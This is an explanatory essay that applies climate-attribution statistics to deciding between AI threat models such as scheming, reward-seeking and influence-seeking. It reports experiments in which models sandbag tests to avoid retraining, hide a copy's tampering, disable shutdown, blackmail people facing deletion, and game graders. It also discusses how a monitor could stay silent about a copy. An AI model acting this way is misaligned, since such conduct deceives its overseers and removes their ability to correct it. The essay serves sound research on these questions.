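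Lucarini and Chekroun recommend taking fingerprints from many runs of one model instead of averaging different models, because these may recover from disturbances at different rates. Gillett and colleagues use a multi-model average for their main estimate. Their test on models left out of the average suggests that averaging does little harm to estimates of global greenhouse warming, but the test couldn't reveal a tipping point missing from every model.

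A changing climate may also become more or less variable, but the noise estimate comes from control runs of an unchanging climate. *Theoretical tools for understanding the climate crisis from Hasselmann's program and beyond* (2023) notes that the classical method cannot account for a change in variability.

### Attribution without scaling factors

A regression lets each scaling factor take any value, so it doesn't use physical knowledge about the size of each effect. This is a problem for weak forcings, because a small response is hard to distinguish from noise in the simulations. Its pattern is therefore uncertain, and the regression may be unable to rule out the weak forcing as the whole explanation.

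Ribes, Zwiers and colleagues (2017), in *A new statistical approach to climate change detection and attribution*, removed the scaling factors. They still assume that the effects of separate causes add up, but they treat both the size and the pattern of each simulated effect as uncertain estimates, then use the observations to correct them. For a single number, such as a trend in global temperature, the correction is

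estimated effect = simulated effect + (variance of that effect ÷ total variance) × (observed change − simulated total).

The observed trend for 1951–2010 was 0.65°C of warming. The models simulated +0.80°C from human influence, with a 90% range of 0.39 to 1.21°C, and −0.01°C from natural forcings, with a range of −0.03 to 0.02°C. The simulated total was 0.14°C above the observed trend.

These ranges imply standard deviations of about 0.25°C for the human effect and 0.015°C for the natural one, compared with 0.08°C for internal variability. The human effect accounts for about 90% of the total variance, so about 90% of the correction applies to it, lowering its estimate by 0.13°C, to 0.67°C. The natural effect barely changes. Ribes and colleagues give 90% ranges of +0.67 ± 0.12°C for human influence and −0.01 ± 0.02°C for natural forcings.

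They also tested each explanation separately. Neither internal variability alone nor natural forcings alone fitted the observations, with probabilities too small for the calculation to distinguish from zero. Human forcings fitted the observations both alone and combined with natural forcings, so the trend gives no evidence of a natural contribution.

Tuning is a bigger problem here than in a regression, because no scaling factor corrects the size of the simulated warming. If modellers had adjusted their models towards the observed 0.65°C, the agreement would partly result from that adjustment, and the spread between models would understate the uncertainty. Tuning is much less of a problem for the case against natural forcings. Making a model more sensitive would slightly increase the natural cooling of 0.01°C, so it could not produce 0.65°C of warming.

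The uncertainty also depends on how models are assumed to differ from the truth. Ribes and colleagues assume that the real climate differs from any one model about as much as the models differ from one another. They also tested the assumption that the models scatter around the truth, so that their errors cancel when averaged. This narrowed the range for human-caused warming from 0.55–0.80°C to 0.64–0.82°C. But the estimated warming from all forcings became 0.72–0.83°C, above the observed warming, and the models only just agreed with the observations. The first assumption therefore seems better, though it would still fail if the real response lay far outside the range of the models.

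### Necessary and sufficient causes

Hannart and Naveau (2017), in *Probabilities of causation of climate changes*, criticise attribution studies for never defining "cause" mathematically. Researchers have often treated the probability that a scaling factor is above zero as the probability that the forcing caused the change, but a regression coefficient has no formal causal meaning.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed an alternative, a mathematical theory of causation based on counterfactuals, or what would have happened if something had been different. He and several climate researchers applied it to the European heatwave of 2003 in *Causal counterfactual theory for the attribution of weather and climate-related events* (Hannart et al., 2015). They defined the event as a summer at least 1.6°C warmer than normal across Europe, and took its probability in any one year to be p₁ =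 0.008 with human carbon dioxide emissions and p₀ = 0.0008 without them. They chose these figures arbitrarily from wide ranges, so the results are only illustrative.

The probability of necessary causation, PN, is the probability that the heatwave would not have happened without the emissions, given that both occurred:

PN = 1 − p₀/p₁ = 0.9.

The probability of sufficient causation, PS, is the probability that adding the emissions would have produced the heatwave, given a world that had neither:

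PS = 1 − (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀) = 0.0072.

The emissions were therefore very probably necessary for the heatwave but far from sufficient. Similarly, if someone fires a gun in an apparently empty place and hits a person a kilometre away, the victim would have been safe without the shot, but such a shot would almost never hit anyone. Hannart and colleagues suggest that courts assigning blame mainly need the probability that a cause was necessary (PN), while policymakers also need the probability that it was sufficient.

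The ratio p₁/p₀ is the likelihood ratio for the heatwave, here 10, so PN is 1 minus its inverse. The likelihood ratio is used to compare hypotheses about whether a cause was present, whereas PN is the probability that, given the cause was present and the heatwave occurred, the heatwave would not have happened without it.

*Probabilities of Causation* (2013) explains that frequencies alone can't establish PN or PS. The formulas also require that emissions never prevent a heatwave that would otherwise have happened. This is doubtful for a particular summer because even a small change can alter the weather. Without this assumption, the formulas still give minimum values for PN and PS. If the weather in the two worlds were completely unrelated, PN would be 0.9992 instead of 0.9.

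The answer also depends on how researchers define the event. If the event is at least one such heatwave in 200 years, the probabilities of necessary causation (PN) and sufficient causation (PS) are both about 0.8. This assumes the climate stays constant over the 200 years, which probably makes PS too high.

Hannart and Naveau extended the idea to long-term trends, defining the event as warming above a threshold. In an invented example, warming averages 0.7°C with human influence and zero without it, and internal variability has a standard deviation of 0.15°C in both cases. The observed warming is 0.65°C. The last column gives the probability that human influence was both necessary and sufficient, p₁ − p₀.

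| Event | p₁ | p₀ | PN | PS | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any warming | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| At least 0.35°C | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| At least 0.65°C | 0.63 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The middle threshold best separates the cases with and without human influence, because some warming would often happen without it, and warming as large as the observed amount would not always happen with it. Hannart and Naveau propose choosing the threshold that gives the highest probability in the last column. They obtained 0.95 when testing whether human carbon dioxide emissions caused the warming trend, and 0.43 for human influence on global precipitation patterns. The lower value does not rule out human influence on precipitation, because PN or PS could still be high.

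In this approach, a fingerprint is a feature that would almost always appear with the cause and almost never without it. To find one in a large set of temperatures, Hannart and Naveau use Hasselmann's filter. The signal is the difference between the simulated worlds with and without the cause, and the noise includes model and measurement errors.

To find out whether greenhouse gases caused a change, researchers using the counterfactual approach need simulations with every forcing except greenhouse gases, whereas many fingerprint studies have used simulations with greenhouse gases alone. The two designs give the same answer only if the effects of the different forcings add together. In the earlier example, removing greenhouse gases would lower the temperature by 1.56°C, while adding them to an undisturbed climate would raise it by 1.68°C.

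## Whether AI threat models predict different things about present systems

Climate researchers can tell whether warming comes from carbon dioxide or a brighter sun by measuring the temperature of the upper stratosphere. AI risk researchers also need to distinguish between possible causes. A threat model is an account of how an AI system would come to cause severe harm. Several threat models end in similar disasters but call for different precautions. Researchers can test these models before a disaster only if the models predict different things about present systems.

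### Four accounts of how an AI might come to act harmfully

Developers train an AI model by repeatedly adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs score well. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, and a program or a person gives the attempt a score called the reward. The weights are then adjusted to make whatever behavior earned a high reward more likely. After training, developers deploy the model, or put it to use. The four accounts differ on what training produces inside the model.

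Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing goals the developers did not intend. A scheming AI would behave well in training to reach deployment, where it would have a better chance of gaining power. It could use that power for almost any long-term goal.

*Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is mainly concerned with AIs that pursue reward or selection for its own sake. "Fitness" is a term from evolutionary biology, and here a pattern of thinking is fit if training tends to preserve it. A reward-seeker pursues reward on the current episode, which is the set of actions that share one reward. An influence-seeker tries to be the system that does the work in deployment, and will give up reward if that helps. It resembles a schemer, but it cares about influence only through the current round of selection or deployment, whereas a schemer may plan for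 decades.

Redwood Research uses the term "kludge" for a collection of separate learned habits with no overall goal. These habits, such as flattering the user or writing in the exact answers that a faulty test checks for, happened to earn reward. Redwood Research suspects that such AIs are less dangerous because they have less ambition and may stop behaving coherently in unusual circumstances.

Under the last account, incoherent error, the AI has no stable aim. It causes harm by mistake, and a second attempt at the same task may fail in a different way or succeed.

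Words such as "seek" can overstate how deliberate this is, because an AI can act as though it pursues reward without reasoning about reward at every step.

### Why training looks the same under three of them

In December 2025 Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research published the behavioural selection model, which treats training as a selection process. It asks which "cognitive patterns", meaning pieces of internal processing that influence what the AI does, would cause themselves to survive training and influence the AI's behaviour in deployment. Their causal graph shows the outcomes that an AI's actions can bring about, with arrows from causes to effects. In simplified form it runs:

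actions → task results → reward → selection by training → influence in deployment → long-term power → some long-term goal

Suppose developers have an AI write a program and score the program with a set of tests, one of which is faulty. An AI made of habits aims at passing the tests, near the start of the chain. A reward-seeker aims at the next link, reward, and an influence-seeker aims at influence in deployment. A schemer aims at the far end and needs all the earlier links to get there. All four will therefore try to pass the tests, and if exploiting the faulty test raises the score, they will exploit it, which researchers call reward hacking.

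If the probability of reward hacking in training is 0.9 under all three accounts, observing it gives a likelihood ratio of 1 between any two of them. The same is true of good behaviour that earns reward. Observing a thousand more training runs wouldn't help distinguish the accounts, just as longer temperature records couldn't distinguish the imaginary cause X from greenhouse gases.

The three accounts make identical predictions only if a single behaviour earns the most reward and training finds it. Real training only partly achieves this, and Redwood Research concedes that it is hard to know how close it comes. Incoherent error predicts something different, because an AI that fails at random would not score consistently well. Good training results are therefore evidence against it, at least on tasks like those in training.

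An AI with good intentions might also exploit the faulty test if the developers had told it that this was acceptable. Some developers deliberately give such permission, a technique called inoculation prompting, so that training doesn't reward the AI for disobeying. They can then withdraw the permission and see whether the reward hacking continues. If it does, something is wrong with the AI's motives, but developers can't tell from this result which motive is responsible.

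Since training behaviour can't distinguish between the accounts, the choice depends on what Mallen and Shlegeris call implicit priors, the kinds of thinking that training tends to produce when several would score equally well. These act as the prior odds in Bayes' theorem. Redwood Research argues that a single goal that applies everywhere is simpler than a collection of habits, which favours schemers and fitness-seekers. A schemer also needs an extra step of reasoning, that it should pursue reward only while this serves its long-term goal. The model never uses the second half of that thought in training, so it might disappear and leave a fitness-seeker. The argument is plausible, but it only concerns which outcome to expect, and Redwood Research acknowledges that it also counts against the unusual tactics of influence-seekers.

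### Where the predictions part

The accounts predict different behavior when an AI can get what it pursues by doing something that training would not have rewarded. Redwood Research's clearest proposal is the "honest test", in which developers truthfully offer the AI full control over its weights and training process inside an isolated computer system. A reward-seeker should set its reward to the maximum, even if it knows that the developers will then refuse to deploy it. An influence-seeker or a schemer should decline, because accepting would prevent the deployment it needs.

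The test works only if the AI believes the offer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reward-seeker has a 0.8 probability of accepting an offer it believes, and a schemer has a 0.05 probability. Acceptance then favours reward-seeking over scheming by 16 to 1, and refusal favours scheming by nearly 5 to 1. If the AI suspects a trick, the reward-seeker's probability might fall to 0.1. Acceptance would then favour reward-seeking by only 2 to 1, and refusal would provide almost no evidence either way.

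Attempts by an AI to seize control of its reward during ordinary use could provide similar evidence. A reward-seeker must get its reward within the current episode and may not care whether it is caught afterwards, whereas a schemer can wait. A series of clumsy, easily discovered attempts would therefore point towards reward-seeking, unless developers had already trained the AI to avoid them.

Developers also use AI models to check the work of other AI models. A reward-seeker monitoring a copy of itself should report the copy's misconduct, because its own reward depends on accurate reporting and not on what happens to the copy. A schemer has a reason to keep quiet, and an influence-seeker might too, if it realises that a report would lead the developers to withdraw both copies. This difference may not last as AIs become more capable, because a reward-seeking monitor has no reason to expect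 a reward for reporting misconduct that is too subtle for the developers to recognise even on careful inspection.

Long time horizons are the most direct way to tell schemers from the rest. A schemer could gain from sabotage that has benefits only in later models, while a pure reward-seeker could not. But real motives are probably mixed, and Redwood Research thinks a little long-term ambition could lead a reward-seeker to commit a lot of such sabotage, because it may sacrifice little reward and carry little risk of being caught. Mixed motives affect the honest test less, since a large immediate reward should outweigh a weak long-term aim.

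A reward-seeker's time horizon also depends on what it treats as one episode. If it treats each short task as a separate episode, it has no time to seize power before the reward arrives. If it treats an entire deployment as one episode, seizing power could become a way to get a high reward.

A related distinction can't show up in ordinary training at all. An AI might pursue the "return" on each individual action instead of the reward on the whole episode. The return at step t is

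Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ, at most 1, reduces the value of later rewards. Developers usually give a language model one reward at the end of an episode. With γ equal to 1, every action then has a return equal to that reward, so the two kinds of AI behave identically. They may still carry different risks, because a single action is hardly enough to take over the world, and an AI that cares only about its current action has less reason to cooperate with its later ones. Developers could separate the two by adding a different score for each action.

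Fitness-seeking makes no single prediction about how an AI will behave when it believes nobody is watching. Some fitness-seekers might act as though they were in training no matter how strong the evidence that they were not. Others might act on different motives, good or bad, once they believed they were in deployment. Worse behaviour when unobserved is therefore compatible with both scheming and one version of fitness-seeking.

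The first six rows of the table come from Redwood Research, and the last row follows from the definitions. An empty cell means there is no stated prediction. A prediction counts as made in advance if Redwood Research proposed it without citing a result.

| Present observable | Scheming | Reward-seeking | Influence-seeking | Patchwork of habits | Incoherent error | Pairs it helps to separate | Made in advance? |
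|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits scoring flaws in training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | | None | No, reward hacking was already common |
| Takes the reward in an honest test that it believes | No | Yes | No | | | Reward-seeking from scheming or influence-seeking | Yes |
| Makes easily discovered grabs at its reward | Unlikely | Likely, until trained out | Unlikely | | | Reward-seeking from scheming or influence-seeking | Partly, signs of reward-seeking had appeared |
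| Reports misconduct by its own copy | Unlikely | Likely, if developers could recognise it | Uncertain | | | Reward-seeking from scheming | Yes |
| Sabotage that pays off only in later models | Has a reason | Little reason if motive is pure | Little reason if motive is pure | | | Scheming from the other two, weakly | Yes |
| Competent pursuit of a goal in unfamiliar settings | Possible | Possible | Possible | Unlikely | | Patchwork from the other three | Yes |
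| Failures recur in the same direction when a task is repeated | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Incoherent error from the rest | Follows from definitions |

No row cleanly separates scheming from influence-seeking. Schemers and influence-seekers differ mainly in what they would do after gaining secure power, and even that difference may shrink. Redwood Research worries that an influence-seeker might adopt longer-term goals on reflection once it was capable enough to take over. A diagnosis of an AI's motives that was correct at the end of training could then become wrong during deployment.

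Testing an AI for dangerous motives can also lead developers to change the AI, whereas looking for stratospheric cooling doesn't alter how carbon dioxide causes it. Developers who find a reward-seeker are likely to train it until the warning signs disappear. This may remove the motive, or it may select for an AI that no longer believes honest tests, or for an influence-seeker or schemer that never showed the signs. A clean result after such training is about as probable under the most dangerous accounts as under the harmless ones. Redwood Research thinks competition could push developers to train this way anyway, if the alternatives are to deploy a visibly misaligned model or fall behind their rivals.

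### The argument over looking "pretty great until it explodes"

People in the field disagree about whether their broader theories of catastrophe should have made testable predictions by now. Two of them argued the point in 2023 on LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place, in a feedback thread called *How do you feel about LessWrong these days?*

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, complained that people rarely bet on their beliefs about AI catastrophe or put numbers on them. He thought it was no coincidence that many of the standard ideas predicted nothing testable until AI had begun its final, rapid rise in capability. Oliver Habryka, who runs the website LessWrong, was willing to try some bets but thought they would be hard to devise. He compared the task to making predictions about the cryptocurrency exchange FTX before it collapsed in 2022. He expected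 AI "to look pretty great until it explodes", because both AIs and the institutions that build them are under pressure to hide problems.

Turner replied that a theory which allows almost anything before the catastrophe should lose credibility to one that predicts the present more precisely. If one theory assigns a probability of 0.1 to each of ten outcomes and another assigns 0.6 to the one that occurs, the outcome favours the second theory by 6 to 1. Habryka answered that his model would probably make the same short-term predictions as Turner's, so present evidence would not favour either model. He accepted that it would count against him if people were still alive in 20 or 30 years.

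Habryka's answer is consistent, because someone can accept Turner's account of today's AI and add a separate claim about what happens later. Both views then predict today's AI equally well, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1. But this also means Habryka can't use today's AI as evidence for the later claim, so he has to rely on other arguments for it.

Turner denied that the models agreed about the present. He argued that common parts of the case for catastrophe do imply things about current systems, and that several had turned out wrong:

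- If human goals were extremely hard to specify, it should have been very hard to get GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of the time, to help people in the way they wanted. It was not.
- If an AI's reasoning about its own future behaviour required great philosophical progress, Constitutional AI should have gone badly. In that method, a model judges possible training examples against written principles, and its judgements determine what it learns. It worked fairly well.
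- If intelligence and goals came as a package, researchers should have struggled to change one without the other. Turner had used "steering vectors", which alter a model's behaviour by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity, and they worked.
- If a single unified goal were the simplest way to do well in training, networks trained on many tasks should already tend to have one. Turner counted this as another failed prediction.

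Both sides made forecasts in advance only for the third item. According to Turner, he predicted the steering results in a conversation with Habryka, who expected the opposite. In the other cases, Turner worked out afterwards what the theory should have predicted, and his reading may be biased because he is a critic of the theory.

The first item shows the difficulty. Another participant in the thread recalled that in 2019 people on the forum discussed examples such as a cleaning robot that breaks a vase because nobody told it not to. He thought many would now deny that this had ever been the main problem. Some earlier writing supports that denial. A paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation long associated with the pessimistic view, had warned that a machine could understand its designers' intentions and still not act on them. A comment on an earlier post about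 vases had warned that methods that worked for such robots might fail for very intelligent systems. GPT-4's helpfulness is therefore evidence against the view that conveying human wishes was the hard part, but much weaker evidence against views that had already placed the difficulty elsewhere.

Attempts to bet on the disagreement didn't settle much either. Turner had failed to agree on a bet with Nate Soares, the institute's head. Paul Christiano, a more optimistic researcher, had tried with Eliezer Yudkowsky, its founder, but they agreed on little beyond a bet about when AI would solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. A defender of Yudkowsky argued that eventual outcomes are easier to predict than the steps leading to them. Someone who understood physics might have predicted that people would eventually send a probe to the Moon without knowing what rockets would look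 like in five years.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a response by the AI company Mechanize to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, makes a more careful demand for tests. Mechanize asks that predictions about a hostile superintelligence follow from a theory with some support. It agrees that it would be unreasonable to ask for evidence from a hostile superintelligence that already exists. But it calls a theory of deep learning "functionally unfalsifiable" if the theory makes testable predictions only about superintelligent AIs.

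A reply, *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, offers a reason for the lack of evidence. Current AIs probably know that developers are testing them, and future ones will probably know whether they could survive independently or take over. An AI that knows it can't succeed may not try. This explains why good behaviour would be weak evidence of good motives. Experimenters can test the explanation by varying whether an AI has reason to think it could succeed, since attempts should become more common when it does.

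### Does the theory apply to today's AI?

Another defence is that theories of catastrophe concern systems that don't exist yet, so today's systems are outside their scope. One participant in the LessWrong thread compared judging these theories by current AI to judging someone's theory of Go by their opinion of a chess move. On this view, correct statements about current AI shouldn't count in a theory's favour either, and critics have to attack its arguments instead.

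Thane Ruthenis (2023) developed this defence at length in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Ruthenis argued that the classic warnings came from thinking about humans, who form hidden plans, deceive each other and fight over small differences in values, and that the worry is about AI that could do the same more effectively. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, showed no sign of this hidden plotting, and Ruthenis agreed with the optimists that they probably never would. The optimists took this as evidence that AGI would be safe, but Ruthenis concluded that language models were not on the way to AGI.

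Ruthenis also thought that the same limits made language models both safe and less capable than people. AI companies are trying to remove those limits. A researcher who had correctly concluded that language models were safe might change the design slightly, still think of the result as a language model, and not notice that the reasons for its safety no longer applied.

This argument does lead to predictions about current AI. Ruthenis expected that language models made a thousand times larger with the existing training methods would not develop their own long-term aims or invent whole new scientific fields by themselves. A model that did either would contradict the argument. But as a long review posted below the essay points out, it would be hard to say when that had happened, because "language model" is vague. Developers now train these models on images as well as text, and use much more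 reinforcement learning on some than on others.

The reviewer thought the thesis was overstated in other ways too. A model that learns to predict text written by people with goals might acquire something like goals itself. Existing AIs also do so many different tasks with fairly simple methods that they probably share some of the brain's important abilities. If so, studying them should reveal something about more general systems.

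Yet the reviewer did not think that the good behaviour of current AI refuted the warnings. Catastrophe becomes likely, on this account, only when three conditions hold together:

- the AI has a complex goal that is hard to specify correctly;
- it has to make decisions in situations that developers can't imitate well in training, where a mistake could be catastrophic;
- it is capable enough to make such a mistake.

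No AI system met all three conditions at the time of the review, so the theories that predicted catastrophe also predicted roughly the level of good behaviour that people saw. This defends the theories better than declaring current AI irrelevant, because it specifies when the danger should begin. As AIs take on harder tasks with less supervision, the theories' predictions must start to differ from those of rival theories.

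Other critics rejected Ruthenis's comparison with humans. People plot and fight, but they also mostly care about others and have not destroyed the world, so the comparison could support either conclusion. To choose between them, someone would have to show that a future AI would share the mechanism that produces human scheming.

Another objection was that dangerous goal-directedness might come in degrees. Manabe and Wetherald's calculation for doubled carbon dioxide could be tested early because a small increase in the gas produces a small version of the same stratospheric cooling. Similarly, if scheming grows gradually with ability, each new generation of AI is evidence about it, though a weaker AI may show no trace of scheming if it appears only above some threshold. Systems as useful as the language models of 2023 could have been as driven by their own goals as chimpanzees, which mostly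 need treats to cooperate. The models were much easier to direct, which is some evidence about how much goal-directedness a given level of usefulness requires.

One pessimist in the LessWrong thread predicted that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that had made GPT-4 helpful, would break down in AIs that were opaque, pursued goals over many steps and understood their own situation well. He did not expect those AIs to misunderstand instructions or look foolish, so their helpfulness in ordinary conversation would not count against his prediction. He judged GPT-4 opaque but not very goal-directed, with a middling understanding of its situation, so his prediction applies to later models that meet all three conditions.

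## Experiments that try to tell the causes of AI misbehaviour apart

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured whether current models fail in the same way each time they repeat a task, as expected if they were pursuing a wrong goal, or in different ways, as expected if their errors were incoherent. One of the researchers, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, had suggested in 2023 that the more intelligent something is, the less its behaviour looks like the pursuit of a single goal.

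### Splitting error into bias and variance

The researchers gave a model the same task many times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how much the separate answers scatter around that average. The main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = total variance ÷ total error

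It is 0 if the model fails in the same way every time, and 1 if its failures have no consistent direction.

In programming tasks, the model's code scores 1 for each automated test it passes and 0 for each it fails. If the code passes a test with probability p, the average squared error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p).

| Test | Pass rate | Error | Bias² | Variance |
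|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Total | | 1.60 | 1.26 | 0.34 |

The error-incoherence is 0.34 ÷ 1.60, or 21%. If a better model passes test A half the time, the total error falls to 1.10, but the variance rises to 0.59 and the error-incoherence to 54%. The better model's error-incoherence is higher only because it sometimes passes a test that the old model always failed. With this kind of scoring, error-incoherence is the chance that a second attempt would pass a test that the first attempt failed.

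For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues used a version based on the probability the model assigns to each answer. They calculated it in three ways and got similar results.

### Longer reasoning, larger models

The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, which comes in several sizes. More capable models have since replaced all of these. The tasks included answering science and general knowledge questions, repairing real software, and answering questions about AI risk, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question.

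The longer a model reasoned or acted, the larger the share of its error that came from variance (its "incoherence"). Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were again more incoherent, though about equally accurate. But when the researchers gave the models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. Length is therefore probably not the cause. A model may instead take longer on attempts where its reasoning has become muddled.

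Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, their errors were less consistent, although that trend was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced the variance without changing the bias, but an AI that acts in the world often can't use this method because it can't undo an action and try again.

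The researchers also trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance, so they learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. In a separate survey, one group of people ranked AIs, animals, humans and organisations by intelligence, and another ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent were ranked as less coherent, though this is evidence about people's impressions more than about AI.

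Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AIs will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

### Does bias mean a wrong goal?

A model that always gives the same wrong answer may have learned a false fact, it may misread the question the same way each time, or the answer key may be wrong. Each of these produces bias without a wrong goal. Researchers also can't tell from bias whether a model is scheming, seeking reward, or repeating a fixed bad habit.

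Variance doesn't rule out a wrong goal either. Suppose an AI sabotages one task in 100, picking the task at random so that nobody sees a pattern. The error is 0.01 and the squared bias is only 0.0001, so the error-incoherence is 99%, even though the AI is following a plan. An AI that sabotaged tasks only in particular circumstances would show bias only if researchers happened to test it in those circumstances.

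The choice of tasks limits the conclusion further. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the model's average departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what the developers intended. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks, which had clear right answers. They worry that it will come to dominate where developers have chosen a poor objective, because the other errors shrink as models improve. The study therefore measures how AIs fail when trained on the right objective, and is much weaker evidence about the failures a wrong objective would cause, which several threat models are about.

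### Changing the setting to test a motive

Model forensics tries to find out why a model took a particular worrying action. *Model Incrimination* (2026), by Aditya Singh, Gerson Kroiz, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, uses a two-step method. Investigators first read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before acting, and list possible motives. They then change the instructions or surroundings in ways that should affect the behaviour under one motive but not another. Because the chain of thought can misrepresent what drives the model, they use it mainly as a source of hypotheses.

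The paper uses six test environments. The table lists six cases from the paper or the group's related work, as described by Aditya Singh and Gerson Kroiz and in a later post, *If we had a misalignment warning shot*. Kimi and DeepSeek are Chinese model families.

| Task | Behaviour | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve a funding email for a company whose product helps a state track an ethnic minority | Kimi K2.5 warns the investors in 65% of runs | Remove the ethical concerns from the company's files | 35% |
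| Report anything suspicious about a test that an earlier copy of the model has made too easy | DeepSeek R1 conceals the tampering in 47% of runs | Say that a human developer did it | 7% |
| Find a secret number from unreliable hints | Kimi K2 Thinking looks up the answer in 77% of runs | Make the hints reliable | 8% |
| Take an arithmetic test on which a high score prevents deployment | DeepSeek R1 deliberately scores low in 60.5% of runs | Clarify what the developers want | 4% |
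| Add an automatic error check to a program that is full of errors | Kimi K2 Thinking avoids fixing them in 13% of runs | Reduce the number of errors | Falls steadily |
| Write general instructions for solving problems | Kimi K2 Thinking writes in the answers to the sample problems | Make it note whether it risks doing so | Stops |

The error-checking case is the clearest example of the method. Kimi wrote in its reasoning that fixing the errors would be a lot of work. If it was avoiding effort, it should have taken fewer shortcuts when there were fewer errors, and it did. If it had mistakenly thought the errors should stay, it should sometimes have recommended leaving them when asked about the same situation in the third person, but it never did. The group concluded that the shortcut was deliberate.

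The group counts a harmful act as misalignment only if the AI knew it was going against the user's intentions, and otherwise as a mistake. The group expected that if Kimi knew the user would object to a shortcut, it would hide the shortcut by asking for a code review too narrow to catch it. Kimi did not ask for narrow reviews more often after taking shortcuts. The group treats this as only weak evidence that the shortcuts were mistakes, because Kimi may have suspected a test, misunderstood the choice, or been willing to take a shortcut but not to cover it up.

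In the tampering case, the earlier copy had left a note saying that it wanted to keep the model from being used in autonomous weapons. If R1 had concealed the tampering because of the weapons, it should have mattered little who had done it. But R1's rate of concealment fell sixfold when the tamperer was a human, while other models' rates at most halved. R1 expressed doubts about the note nearly as often in both versions, which suggests that it did not just trust its own copy more. Singh and Kroiz concluded that R1 was trying to be consistent with its earlier self. The note's wording was partly responsible for this tendency, since concealment fell considerably when they deleted a sentence in which the copy hoped R1 would understand.

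None of the main threat models includes consistency with an earlier copy as a cause of misbehaviour. Reading the model's reasoning first revealed a candidate cause that a comparison of scheming with reward-seeking would have missed.

The funding email shows why investigators can't just ask a model for its motives. Kimi's explanations mentioned protecting investors every time and legal compliance 97% of the time, but ethics only 84% of the time. Yet removing the ethical content had about three times the effect of any other single change. When Singh and Kroiz made Kimi rank its motives, it put human rights first, which agreed with the experiment.

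The effects of the motives also weren't additive, which is sometimes true of climate forcings too. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden reduced the rate of warnings only from 65% to 59%, a difference that could be due to chance. After the researchers removed several other reasons for concern, the same change reduced the rate from 19% to 3%. Testing one motive at a time would have suggested that the country was irrelevant.

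*Model Incrimination* also reports that reward hacking is strategic in the most capable models but not in weaker ones. A later investigation, *why do models task game*, found that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro gamed its tasks depended on its beliefs about oversight, the grader's ability and the credit for partial success. A simple habit shouldn't depend on all three, so the result favours something closer to reward-seeking, though a large enough collection of habits could produce the same pattern.

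### Resistance to shutdown

Some models solving maths problems disabled their shutdown mechanism, even when told to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda traced it to confusion about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they made clear that the shutdown came first, the behaviour disappeared.

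This experiment is good evidence against a strong drive to survive, but almost no evidence about a weak one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that clear instructions would end the resistance with a probability of 0.95 if confusion had caused it, and 0.1 if a strong drive had. The result would then favour confusion over a strong drive by 9.5 to 1. But a model with a weak drive might also follow clear instructions, perhaps with a probability of 0.8, in which case the result would favour confusion over a weak drive by only about 1.2 to 1.

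The same post lists nine other worrying behaviours that turned out to have "benign explanations", but some of the explanations are incomplete. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people when it faced deletion. Removing an instruction to consider what its situation meant for its goals cut the blackmail rate from 86% to 18%, so the instruction doesn't fully explain the behaviour. In another case, Anthropic traced a model's reckless actions to an excessive drive to finish the user's task, which could do a lot of damage even though it isn't scheming. The group chose the ten cases to show that alarming behaviour often has an innocent cause, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often it does.

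### Did confusion explain o3's low scores?

The documentation for the arithmetic test warned that the developers would not deploy a model that scored above 50% and would instead train it to forget arithmetic. A model might therefore deliberately score low, which is called sandbagging, in order to be deployed, as scheming and influence-seeking both predict. But in its chain of thought, R1 often seemed to take the warning as a request to do badly, which suggested another cause.

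Singh and Kroiz tried two ways of making the developers' intentions clearer without telling the model to do its best. One version removed a sentence about deployment from the request, lengthened the documentation and marked the warning as meant only for developers. The other made it look as though the developers had tried to remove the warning from the model's copy, while keeping the policy in force. With these changes, sandbagging fell from 60.5% to 4.2% in R1 and from 31.6% to 0% in o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. Singh and Kroiz concluded that confusion explained nearly all the sandbagging in both models. They were less confident about o3 because they couldn't see its full reasoning.

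A co-author of an earlier study of o3 disagreed. That study varied both the request and the consequence of a high score. When the consequence was something like an updated spreadsheet or a loss of points, o3 did not sandbag significantly under any request. When high scores threatened its deployment or its knowledge, it often did, even if the request never mentioned deployment. With one very short request, its accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points.

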